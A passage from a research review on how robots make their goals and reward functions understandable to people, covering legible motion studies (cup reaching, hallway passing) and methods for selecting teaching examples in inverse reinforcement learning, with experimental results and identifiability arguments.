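The paths under the cost cap are called a trust region because the model of what the observer thinks is trusted only there. The search runs as before until the path reaches the cap. After that, the robot removes the part of each search step that would raise the cost, so the path can change only in ways that keep its cost at the cap. The result is the same as subtracting a penalty for cost from the legibility score, with the penalty just large enough to keep the path within the cap.

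They tested seven caps using a dot that moved toward one of two goals. The lowest cap allowed only the predictable path, and the other six doubled from 10 to 320. The analysis covered 297 people, who each watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. As in the first test, earlier correct answers scored higher.

The choice of cap accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 2 percent for the type of reach in the first test. Every cap from 20 upward produced clearer motion than the predictable path. The average score was highest at 40, and further exaggeration brought no benefit. Scores did not fall significantly at the highest caps, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to.

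The individual scores suggest a reason. At a cap of 320, people tended either to name the goal almost immediately or to wait until the end of the video, so the scores revealed little about what they thought in the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then had to name the goal. They were right more often, and more confident, with the cap at 40 than with the predictable path or the cap of 320. The p-value printed for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is 0.45, apparently a misprint, since its test statistic (t = 2.43) indicates a significant difference. People who saw the path with the cap of 320 were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001).

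The best cap depends on the scene and the observer. The value of 40 is in units of squared speed for one simple scene, so it does not apply to a robot arm in a kitchen. Dragan and Srinivasa think human movement needs a tighter cap, because even slight exaggeration by the human actor made viewers hesitate. They suggest a robot could learn the cap from the people it works with, or set it based on how ambiguous the scene is.

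### Working beside a robot

How early people stop a video is useful only as a sign of what would happen when they have a task to do. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with HERB in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot fetched one of four colored cups, and the person collected the matching ingredients from color-coded bins. People could start sooner if they recognized earlier which cup HERB was reaching for.

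Each person worked with three kinds of robot motion. Predictable motion went directly to the cup, and legible motion exaggerated the reach. What the researchers call functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and turn on the way. The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and chose the least legible, so the experiment shows a worst case for functional motion.

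The main test was the third order, for which the robot reached for one of two cups standing close together. People took 33 percent less time to identify the right cup with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the possible cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did not differ because the direct reach was already clear enough.

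On the third order, legible motion saved people time at first, but they lost much of it before completing the order. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average difference in total time was not significant (p = 0.27). The videos show that some people identified the cup early, started on the ingredients, and then looked back at the robot to make sure. They might do this less after weeks with the same robot, but each person filled only four orders with each kind of motion.

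The experiment also didn't measure the extra time a legible path can take. The researchers gave every reach the same duration, so HERB moved faster along the longer path. A robot already moving as fast as it safely can would take longer, and its partner would have to wait for the cup. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off explicit for a robot arm that shares control with its user, by weighing how clear each movement is against how close it brings the arm to the goal.

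Twelve of the 18 participants preferred to work with the legible robot. Ratings of trust, fluency and safety did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Several participants found functional motion hard to work with, and one called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up with the robot. Few seemed afraid of the robot, though, and people kept working while its arm was moving.

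The predictability ratings were the reverse of what was expected, as people tended to rate the legible reach as closer to what they would have expected than the direct one. Some called the legible reach direct or efficient. Some described the direct reach as inefficient, and even said it went toward the other cup at first, which it did not. Yet all of them had practiced with the direct reach, and most of the 16 people in the online follow-up, who only watched, had recognized it as the expected motion. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who need to know the goal come to see whatever motion helps them as natural. If so, a collaborator may hardly notice the loss of predictability, although the robot still travels farther.

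Dragan and colleagues recommend legible motion when people have to coordinate with the robot and the scene is ambiguous. They favor predictable motion when people work close to the robot but do not need to infer its goal, because a surprising movement might make people uncomfortable. Functional motion may be good enough for repetitive work that the robot does away from people. The need for exaggeration may decline as people get used to a robot, but Dragan points out that it does not vanish, since people still exaggerate when they work together even though they know well how other people move.

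### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway is usually sure where it is going, but needs to know whether it will pass on their left or their right. The two studies in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* tested how much it matters whether the robot shows its destination or the side it will pass on.

In the first experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two meters wide, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot came toward them. Each person met the robot under five strategies. In one, the robot's motion showed which end of the hallway it was heading for. In another, its motion showed the side on which it would pass, chosen at random beforehand. An adaptive version chose the side that the walker seemed less likely to take. A method called Social Momentum reinforced whichever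 passing side was already emerging from the movements of both the walker and the robot. The last strategy was designed only to avoid collisions.

The researchers calculated how long before the closest approach the robot and the person were already on course to pass comfortably, with at least 0.8 meters between their centers. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance and asked people to rate its competence from 1 to 9.

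| What the robot showed | Comfortable passing settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adaptive | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Showing the destination worked no better than showing nothing. In this corridor case, legible and predictable motion coincide because driving straight ahead already shows where the robot is going. The extra reward for clarity therefore kept the robot on a narrow path down the hallway and gave the walker no new information. People complained that the robot ignored where they were, and one said that it "took the same path I was moving". People also changed speed more abruptly than with any strategy that showed a passing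 side.

Some of the benefit of showing a side may have come from the robot getting out of the way, since it did more of the avoiding under those strategies. The random version helps to separate this effect from that of the signal itself. Walkers and the robot passed on one particular side in 69 percent of all encounters. The random version showed that side only about half the time, yet comfortable passing was still settled almost a second earlier than when the robot showed nothing. An early signal therefore helped even when it pointed to the less usual side. However, people rated the random version as no more competent than the robot that showed nothing, and some complained that it did not adapt to them.

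The timing results are somewhat tentative because the researchers chose that measure after the experiment. When they asked people directly whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between the five strategies. The question may not have measured this well, since people could take "where" to mean the end of the hallway, which was never in doubt.

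A robot might have to travel farther to make its goal clear to a distracted observer. The researchers model an inattentive pedestrian by dividing all the costs by a number λ that grows with distraction. In the table-top example, an observer with λ = 2 who sees the bend through (1.5, 2) would give the right-hand object a probability of only 0.64, compared with 0.76 for an attentive observer.

In the second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. They met the robot under Social Momentum, the adaptive strategy and the strategy that showed nothing. Comfortable passing was again settled earliest with Social Momentum, 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 1.78 seconds for the adaptive strategy and 0.81 seconds for the strategy that showed nothing. People also walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with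 the strategy that showed nothing.

The researchers found no evidence that the benefit differed between distracted and undistracted walkers. Distraction did seem to affect what people noticed, because the distracted walkers rated all three strategies about the same. The robot never went faster than 0.33 meters per second, which gave even inattentive people plenty of time to react, but they would have less time if it moved at a normal walking pace.

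Both studies measured how people walked, how they and the robot avoided each other, and what people thought of the robot. Neither measured how much efficiency the robot lost by making detours, which were widest and began earliest under Social Momentum.

### Exaggerating only when the scene requires it

For the unambiguous tea order, a longer path would have had no benefit. A robot can avoid this waste by checking how ambiguous the scene is before it decides how to move. Shi and colleagues' system can produce any level of legibility, but someone has to request the level. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* adds an automatic choice between a legible and a predictable style.

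The system starts with an ordinary diffusion model trained on 200 simulated demonstrations, ranging from nearly straight paths to strongly curved ones. The researchers freeze this model and train two small networks to steer it, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Predictable motion here means the shortest path, on the assumption that the observer expects efficiency.

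In principle, a scene is ambiguous if an observer watching the robot take the efficient path would not be much surer of the true goal than of some other goal. To avoid calculating how likely the observer would think each goal is, the system draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal, extending somewhat beyond the goal. The robot uses the legible style if another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, and otherwise takes the efficient path.

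In simulation, the researchers compared the system with the unmodified diffusion model and with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser, which always exaggerates. They scored each path for how far it stayed from the wrong object, especially early on, and for how short it was. Both scores are on a scale set by the training demonstrations, and higher is better.

When a robot arm reached for one of two blocks in an ambiguous scene, the new system's motion was less clear than Legibility Diffuser's but much more efficient. It scored 0.70 for distance from the wrong block and 0.43 for efficiency, compared with 0.89 and 0.13 for Legibility Diffuser and 0.52 and 0.67 for the unmodified model. In unambiguous scenes, its efficiency rose to 0.80, compared with 0.31 for Legibility Diffuser and 0.65 for the unmodified model. A simulated mobile robot showed the same pattern. The comparison with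 Legibility Diffuser depends partly on how strongly the researchers set it to exaggerate its motion.

The system also ran on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to produce a path, which is slow for a person waiting to see which object the robot will reach for. No study has yet tested whether people find its paths clearer, and all the scenes had only two goals. With more goals, the ellipse could make the system exaggerate its motion where that wouldn't help, such as when the target object has a close neighbor on each side.

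## How a robot selects examples that teach its reward function

A robot that teaches through selected examples avoids the detours of legible motion but takes up the observer's time. How much the observer learns in that time depends on which scenes the robot picks and on how the observer reasons about the robot's behavior in them.

### What one example rules out

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that crosses a grid with patches of mud. Each step lowers the robot's reward by 1, and driving through a muddy cell lowers it by an extra amount m. The true value of m is 3, but the person watching doesn't know it. They first see the robot take two extra steps to avoid one muddy cell. This detour makes sense only if m is at least 2, but it doesn't reveal the exact value.

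Next, the robot comes to a muddy cell that it could avoid only by taking four extra steps, and it drives through. For the robot, crossing the mud is therefore no worse than taking four extra steps, so m is at most 4. Further scenes with one muddy cell in the way cannot narrow this range, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so the robot never has the option of a detour that adds exactly three.

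A scene with more mud can narrow the possible range of m. If three muddy cells lie across the direct route, the robot accepts a detour of eight steps but refuses one of ten. The total penalty for the three cells must be between 8 and 10, so m is between 2.67 and 3.33.

| Muddy cells on the direct route | Extra steps needed to avoid them | What the robot does | What the person can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
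| None | None | Drives straight | Nothing about m |
| 1 | 2 | Goes around | m is at least 2 |
| 1 | 4 | Drives through | m is at most 4 |
| 3 | 8 | Goes around | m is at least 2.67 |
| 3 | 10 | Drives through | m is at most 3.33 |

The same reasoning works for an objective with many weights. If the robot takes the trajectory ξ when it could have taken ξ′, then ξ must have at least as high a reward:

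θ · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

As before, φ stands for the feature totals and θ for the weights. The dot means to multiply each difference by its weight and add the results. In the first mud scene, the robot took two more steps and crossed one fewer muddy cell than it would have on the direct route, so 2θ_step − θ_mud ≥ 0. If the weight for a step is −1, the weight for mud must be −2 or lower.

An objective with two weights can be plotted as a point, with one weight on each axis. The inequality corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and the true weights must lie on one side of it. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The side that remains is called a half-space. Each new example can rule out more possible weights, but a person can learn only the ratios between them, because a robot that counted 10 for a step and 30 for mud would take the same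 routes as one that counted 1 and 3.

### Searching for the best scenes

Huang and colleagues turn the choice of scenes into a search. They assume that the person knows which features matter to the robot and has to learn only the weights. If θ* stands for the true weights and ξ₁ to ξₙ for the robot's best trajectories in the scenes E₁ to Eₙ, the robot looks for

the scenes E₁, …, Eₙ with the highest P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

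The observer model supplies this probability through Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

This is inverse planning with candidate weights in place of candidate goals, and the observer updates their belief after every example.

The driving simulator in Huang and colleagues' experiments has 21,216 scenes, which makes more than 10³⁶ possible sets of ten. The robot can't try them all, so it selects greedily. It first picks the scene that gives the true weights the highest probability, then repeatedly adds the scene that raises that probability the most. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no other scene would raise the probability.

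Suppose the person watching the delivery robot thinks that m is a whole number from 1 to 10 and considers every value equally likely. The true value, 3, starts with a probability of 0.1. If the robot shows the two-step detour first, the person can rule out only m = 1, and the probability rises to 0.11. Refusing a four-step detour would raise it to 0.25. Refusing the ten-step detour is the best first example because it leaves only 1, 2 and 3, which raises the probability to 0.33. When the robot then accepts the eight-step detour, the person can also rule out 1 and 2. Only 3 remains, so the search ends after two examples.

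Greedy selection works well here because an example rules out the same weights whenever the person sees it, so showing it later never makes it more useful. If the observer initially considers all weights equally likely and rules out weights completely, greedily chosen scenes rule out at least 63 percent as many wrong weights as the best possible set of the same size.

### The smallest set of examples

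Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest sufficient set of examples. The learner only needs to find weights that produce the robot's behavior everywhere, a set Brown and Niekum call the behavioral equivalence class. It doesn't have to find the exact weights, since infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behavior. For example, someone who believes that m is 3.2 will predict the delivery robot correctly in all five scenes in the table.

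Their program first works out every half-space that follows from the robot's best behavior in all the scenes, then discards the redundant ones. In the mud example, the limits of 2 and 4 are redundant because 2.67 and 3.33 are tighter. Choosing the fewest examples that together establish all the remaining limits is a standard computer science problem called set cover. The program solves it approximately by repeatedly adding the example that establishes the most limits not yet established. For the delivery robot, it would choose the two scenes with three muddy cells, or a single longer trip that passed both obstacles.

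An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chose examples that shrank the space of remaining weights as much as possible. Brown and Niekum compared it with the set-cover method on 20 random grids with eight features, using single moves as examples and a computer program as the learner. The earlier method stopped too soon. In its most careful version, it chose about 8 moves and took nearly three hours, and the learner made wrong moves in 19 percent of the cells. The set-cover method chose about 17 moves in less than a second, and the learner was wrong in under 1 percent of the cells.

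These learners never forget an example or misjudge a route, but a person who has to compare ten steps with three patches of mud may find the two examples chosen by set cover the hardest in the table.

### Teaching people how a car drives

Huang and colleagues used a simulated car on a three-lane highway to test example selection on people. The car starts in the middle lane with one other car on the road, and it has to either merge into the right lane or keep driving forward. Its objective depends on closeness to the other car, acceleration, changes from its starting speed, turning and distance from its goal. The researchers weighted these factors so that the car was not especially cautious about other cars.

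In most of the scenes, the two cars never get in each other's way. The informative scenes are of three kinds, and in each the car has two possible strategies:

- When another car is in the lane it has to enter, it can speed up and merge in front or slow down and merge behind.
- When another car is ahead of it, it can stay behind or change lanes to pass.
- When another car is close behind it, it can speed up or move out of the way.

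The search selected only one example for an observer who reasons perfectly. In that example, every other set of weights the researchers tried would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory, so a perfect reasoner could rule them all out after seeing it. A person can't see such small differences or tell which weights they rule out.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried five observer models that allow for mistakes. In these models, the observer can still consider a set of weights possible even if it would have led to a slightly different trajectory. Some models measure the difference in reward. For instance, a person who overlooked reward differences of up to 2 units would still think that m might be 2 or 4 after seeing both three-cell mud scenes. Other models are based on the car's positions along the two trajectories, or only on whether the car followed the same strategy in both.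 In some models a large difference rules the weights out, while in others it only makes them less likely.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and divided them among six groups, one for each model, including the perfect reasoner. They excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals, leaving 161. Each person watched the examples selected for their group, one at a time. They then saw six new scenes with four possible trajectories each, chose the one that best matched how the car drives, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong.

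The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with how well people did (r = 0.03). This doesn't rule out a benefit from extra examples, because everyone in a group saw the same ones and the groups differed in the kind of example as well as the number. But a longer list evidently didn't help if it contained the wrong scenes.

Most of the models that allowed for mistakes did little better than the model of a perfect reasoner. The best of them compared the car's positions and completely ruled out any weights that would have led to a clearly different path. People who saw examples chosen with this model scored significantly higher than those who saw the perfect reasoner's single example (p = 0.025). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers picked out this model as the best of five after seeing the scores. The model may have worked because people judge what they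 can see. They may notice that one car passes uncomfortably close to another without being able to work out how much that lowers the first car's reward.

### Showing every strategy

People can also learn from whatever a robot happens to do, so selecting examples is worthwhile only if it teaches them better. Huang and colleagues had another 33 people, 28 after exclusions, watch the car in eight random scenes. To avoid using an unusually good or bad set of scenes, they generated 1,000 random sequences and chose one of medium informativeness. The group taught with the best observer model scored higher than the random-scene group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People who had seen only the perfect reasoner's example seemed to do worse than the random-scene group.

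The answers to individual questions suggested what had gone wrong. People did well on scenes that called for a strategy they had already seen. But on scenes where the car would merge behind another car, people who had only seen it merge in front did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The first group tended to assume that the car always merged in front. When the researchers counted examples in a way that treated such one-sided teaching as harmful, the count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), although they devised the count after noticing the pattern.

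The researchers then extended the search so that, once further examples would hardly raise the probability of the true weights, the robot adds scenes that show any strategies still missing. They tested the change with another 63 people, of whom 53 remained after exclusions. Some saw the best model's examples with the missing strategies added, and others saw one random scene for each strategy.

The first group did significantly better than people who had watched only random scenes (p = 0.049), but the second did not (p = 0.159). Both the observer model and the full range of strategies seem to matter, but the evidence is weak. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the first result for the number of comparisons they made, and a correction would probably make it non-significant. They also report p = 0.07 for the overall effect of showing every strategy, but the test statistic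 they give (F = 1.82) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

### Inferring an objective or copying behavior

A person who inferred the car's weights would not need to see every strategy. Someone who has worked out that the reward function penalizes mud as much as 2 to 4 steps won't conclude from one drive through mud that the car always drives through it. The car study therefore raises the possibility that people sometimes expect the robot to repeat what it did in a similar scene, without inferring its objective. Huang and colleagues also suggest that people might reason in two stages, first deciding which strategy the robot will use and then filling in the details.

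In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues looked for both kinds of reasoning in 147 people. Participants studied examples of a program's choices, predicted what it would do in nine new situations, and described how they had decided. In one task, the program moved over a grid of colored tiles, where each color had its own reward. In the other, it chose drugs for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, with the names disguised. Some participants saw examples selected for someone who infers rewards, while others saw examples selected for someone who copies.

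In the drug task, 78 percent of people described matching each new patient to a similar one they had seen, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was for. People predicted correctly 45 percent of the time with the examples selected for copying and 33 percent with the other examples, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On the colored grid, 27 percent described reasoning about rewards, 15 percent described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same with both types of examples, at 38 and 37 percent. But people who described reasoning about rewards were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who described copying.

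Planning is easier in the grid task, where anyone can see where a move leads, than in the drug task, where few people can work out what a drug will do to six blood measurements. Knowing the program's objective would not help people predict its choices if they couldn't work out the drug's effects. Lage and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters too. A few participants also misjudged which features counted, deciding that the program was heading for the center of the screen even though they had read that its objective depended only on tile color.

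Brown and Niekum's work suggests another reason people might read too much into a one-sided set of examples. They designed a learning program that assumes its teacher chose the examples to be informative. If a certain preference would have called for a different example, the program counts the absence of that example as evidence against the preference. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from fewer examples than an ordinary learning program. A person who knows that a robot chose its examples carefully could reasonably think the same way and conclude that a car that only merged in front has no other strategy. The researchers in the driving study did not ask participants whether they reasoned like this.

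### Choosing what the person does not expect

A person learns little from an example they could have predicted. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the robot should consider what the person already believes. Someone who has seen the delivery robot take a two-step detour around mud knows that the reward function penalizes mud but not by how much, and may well expect the robot to take a four-step detour too. The robot should next show that it drives through the mud when the detour would take four steps.

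Standard IRL calculations miss this because they work out what an example reveals by comparing the robot's route with routes that are the best available except for one wrong move. In the mud scene, the robot on one such route steps aside to avoid the mud and then goes through it anyway. No robot with a consistent objective would take that route, and a person is unlikely to think of it.

Lee and colleagues replace these routes with ones the person might expect. Their program samples several sets of weights that fit what the person has seen so far and computes the route each would produce in a new scene. It selects the example whose comparison with these expected routes rules out the largest share of the remaining weights. Then it updates its model of the person's beliefs and repeats.

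The researchers tested the method online with 216 people, four of whom they later excluded as outliers. Each person learned about robots in three grid tasks. In one, the robot delivered a package, avoiding mud and sometimes visiting a recharging station. In another, it crossed two kinds of tile with different penalties. In the third, it could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each later step. The researchers told participants which features affected the reward but not their weights, and replaced mud and other objects with plain colored shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already thought about the objects. After five or seven examples, participants drew the best route for the robot in six new scenes.

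Half of the participants saw examples selected by the new method, and the rest saw examples selected by comparison with the one-wrong-move routes. In theory, both sets narrowed down the weights equally well by the end. In the easy scenes, the new method's group drew the right route 83 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the other group. In the hard scenes, the new method's group did better, at 44 percent compared with 37 percent (p = 0.048). Overall there was no significant difference. People rated the new method's examples as taking more effort to understand, and they replayed them more often.

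The loss on easy scenes may have come from introducing the features too quickly. For half of each group, the robot introduced them gradually, for example by teaching the trade-off between mud and steps before adding recharging. Among people who saw the surprising examples, those without the gradual introduction were right in 75 percent of the easy scenes. Those who had it were right in 91 percent, about as many as either half of the group taught by the older method. They also had the highest average on the hard scenes, 45 percent, but the differences between the four combinations on those scenes were not significant. People who had both the surprising examples and the gradual introduction found the examples most demanding.

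Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis, reports similar signs of strain in an earlier experiment. The more informative an example was by the program's calculation, the less informative people found it. Making the scenes look simpler helped. When the program chose among equally informative scenes, it could pick one with little clutter that resembled the previous scene, so that the important difference stood out. People taught this way did better on the hardest tests. However, they rated the examples as harder work, which Lee attributes to the study's design.

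### Testing the person along the way

All of these methods choose examples according to what a person should have learned so far, so the third example may confuse someone who missed the point of the second. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the robot checks what the person has learned. It divides its examples into short lessons, such as one on the lower and upper limits of the penalty for mud. After each lesson, the person draws the route they expect the robot to take in a new scene.

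If the route is wrong, the program shows the person the right one, then another example that addresses the mistake, and then gives them another test. If they fail again, they get more tests with corrections until they succeed. Throughout, the program keeps many guesses about the weights the person has in mind, and each example or answer raises the probability of the guesses that fit it. For instance, someone who draws a four-step detour around one muddy cell must think that m is at least 4, so guesses above 4 become more likely and the program selects an example to correct the person.

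The researchers compared this full version with two simpler ones, in the delivery and skateboard tasks. One group only watched examples. Another also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer, but got no further help. The median number of examples and tests combined was the same for every group. After exclusions, 204 of the 206 people remained, 68 in each group.

Lee and colleagues measured mistakes by regret, the reward a robot would lose by taking the person's route instead of the best one. In the delivery task, an unnecessary drive through mud adds 0.64 to the regret. The next table also includes two groups from another experiment in Lee's thesis, who saw the weights directly, as numbers and as a bar graph.

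| What people saw | Average regret, delivery | Average regret, skateboard |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Examples, with tests and answers | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Examples, with tests and extra help | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Weights, examples, tests and extra help | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Across both tasks, extra help reduced regret by 43 percent compared with examples alone, from 0.42 to 0.24 (p = 0.027). Nearly all of the improvement came from the skateboard task, which is harder because fetching the skateboard is worthwhile only if it is close enough and the rest of the trip is long enough. Regret with tests and answers but no extra help fell between the other two versions and did not differ significantly from either.

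People did not notice that they had learned more, and all three groups rated their understanding of the robot about the same. In the skateboard task, those who took tests but got no extra help found the teaching more frustrating and confusing than those who only watched, and several asked for more examples. People's own reports would therefore have been a poor guide for a program trying to tell when they had understood.

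People found the robot's weights easier to learn from than the examples, but those who saw only the weights did worst in both tasks. They could see the weights during the test but still had to find the best route themselves, which is difficult when a skateboard changes the reward for every later step. They also didn't get the practice that tests gave other people, so the comparison does not separate the effect of examples from that of practice. In other tasks, Sanneman and Shah had found that people did best when they saw the weights directly, although the examples in that comparison came from a simpler selection method.

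A more recent method, published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also selects examples to fit what the user currently believes about the reward, but it had not yet been tested on people.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) gave everyone the same lessons but varied the practice tests. One group drew the robot's route as before. Another also explained their answer in writing. A third saw a wrong route based on a common misunderstanding, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. The program presented the wrong routes as mistakes, unlike a robot that departs from its best behavior to teach.

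Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 came back for a second test a day or so later. The practice format made no significant difference to either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, but this difference was not significant either. With only 12 to 14 people in each group at the start and 8 to 12 at the end, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a reliable comparison would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

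The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards. One wrote that picking up a green shape, which stood for a recharging station, would make the trip so much longer that "it is not worth it". Only two mainly copied earlier examples. The others mostly restated the task or described how confident or confused they felt. Those who reasoned about rewards also tended to predict the robot better, as was also the case on Lage and colleagues' colored grid. This reasoning may have made them more accurate, or people who understood the task well may have been better able to explain it in those terms. The researchers had also told participants which features carried rewards, which would have encouraged them to think about rewards.

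Lee found evidence that people may not work out the weights as the models assume. At the end of each task in the closed-loop experiment, participants guessed the weights. Lee checked only whether each guess had the right sign, which shows whether the robot seeks or avoids that thing. Between 52 and 59 percent of people got the signs right, depending on the task and the type of teaching. This share rose with better teaching in the delivery task but not in the skateboard task, even though people's predictions improved most in the skateboard task. Lee suggests that people may have relied more on copying the routes they had seen in this harder task.

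## What a watcher can learn about a goal and about a whole objective

A robot's immediate goal is easier to learn than its whole objective. People who watch an arm reach for one of two cups will soon see which cup it takes, but a robot's objective can remain unclear to them even after lessons and tests. Legible motion teaches people about the goal and selected examples teach them about the objective, and each method assumes they already know much of what the other teaches.

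| | Legible motion | Example selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer must already know | The possible goals and the cost the robot keeps low | The features that count and the goal in each scene |
| What the observer doesn't know | Which goal the robot is heading for | How much each feature counts |
| What the robot may change | Its trajectory | The scenes in which people see it |
| When people see it | During the task, in whatever scene arises | Beforehand, in a training phase |
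| What the person can predict afterwards | Where this movement will end | Roughly how the robot will behave in new scenes |

Researchers still fix the legibility score's cost function in advance. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses total path length. Even in the system by Shi and colleagues, which has no cost function, the observer only has to work out which listed goal is the right one.

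In their work on selecting examples, Huang and colleagues leave the problem of agreeing on which features count to future work, and they treat the car's goal as part of the scene. A car that stays in the middle lane beside another car may be avoiding a risky merge or may just be driving straight on, so only someone who knows where it is supposed to go can learn anything about its caution.

### Why one movement seldom conveys an objective

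Someone watching a reach toward one of two objects only has to learn which object is the goal. The car's objective in Huang and colleagues' study has five weights, which leaves four unknown ratios. If each ratio could take just ten values, there would be 10,000 possible objectives. A maneuver that reveals only which of two strategies the car takes can at best halve the possibilities, so an observer would need up to 14 maneuvers to find the right objective. The real weights vary continuously, so such maneuvers could only narrow them to a range.

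A single scene also leaves some weights untested, such as the weight the objective gives to a laptop at the other end of the room. Making the robot's reach for a cup more legible doesn't reveal that weight, because the direction of the bend depends on where the other cup is, not on that weight.

Even a complete record of what a robot does in one place may not identify its reward function. Suppose a robot can turn right into the garage, or left onto a one-way route through the kitchen to the porch. It always turns left. The reward could be in the kitchen, on the porch or in both, and watching more trips through the same building won't show which. In a building where the kitchen and the porch are behind different doors, the robot has to choose between them.

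Mathematical work on IRL shows how general this problem is. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that a learner who watches an agent in one fixed environment fundamentally cannot identify the true reward function. If the learner can freely change how actions lead from one state to another, it can reconstruct the reward function as fully as theory allows with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. If it has to pick from a limited list of environments, greedy selection is still close to optimal. Huang and colleagues' robot also selects its scenes greedily, but it is the teacher rather than the learner.

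*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds that observing one expert in one environment is not enough. The observer needs to see the same reward function guide behavior in at least two sufficiently different environments. A single expert would be enough if its environment changed over time while its reward function stayed the same.

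According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), watching a noisily rational agent in two environments is typically enough to determine its reward function up to a constant that has no effect on behavior. Noise helps because the frequency of a choice shows how much better it is than the alternative. If a noisily rational delivery robot crosses the mud on 73 percent of its trips when the detour would take four extra steps, an observer can work out that the penalty for crossing the mud is 3. A robot that always takes the best route would cross every time, which shows only that the penalty is no more than 4.

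The result is less encouraging for people than it sounds, because it assumes that the observer knows the probability of every action in every state of both environments. Learning those probabilities would take far more than two demonstrations. The robots that choose examples for people also show only their best behavior, so people can't learn from how often a robot makes the worse choice.

Some differences between reward functions would remain hidden however long someone watched. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that whether these differences matter depends on what the observer needs to know. Someone who will only meet the robot in the first building doesn't need to know whether the kitchen or the porch carries the reward, but a passenger who expects to ride through unfamiliar traffic has to rule out more possibilities.

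### When one example is enough

These arguments seem to conflict with the driving study, where a single example was enough for a perfect reasoner. One example was enough partly because the reasoner only had to compare a sample of possible weights. The example also contained far more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question, because the exact shape of a smooth path depends on the weights.

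Suppose a robot carrying coffee past a laptop chooses its distance d from the laptop to minimize d² + w/d, where d² is the penalty for extra travel, w/d is the penalty for being close, and w is the weight on closeness. The total is lowest when w = 2d³. Someone who saw the cup pass at exactly 1 unit would therefore know that w is 2, while someone who could judge that distance only to within 10 percent would know only that w is between about 1.5 and 2.7.

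Huang and colleagues' simulations show that the importance of choosing good examples depends on the learner. Before testing people, they gave simulated learners eight sequences of examples, one of which consisted of random scenes. The perfect reasoner learned equally well from all eight, but the learners that could not distinguish similar paths or rewards learned very little from the random sequence.

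People may also misperceive the path itself. In *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, McDonough, Hudson and Bach (2019) showed participants videos of an actor reaching for an object. The hand disappeared partway, and participants touched the screen where they had last seen it. When the hand had arched over empty space, they placed it too low, closer to the direct path. When it had headed straight for an obstacle, they placed it too high, as if it had started to clear the obstacle. If people see a robot's movements the same way, they will underestimate the departures from the expected path that could reveal the most about its objective.

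The observer's abilities therefore partly limit what one movement conveys. A person with better eyesight and arithmetic would learn more from a cup passing close to a laptop, but would still not learn how much weight the robot's objective gives to a laptop at the other end of the room.

### Knowing the objective but not the goal

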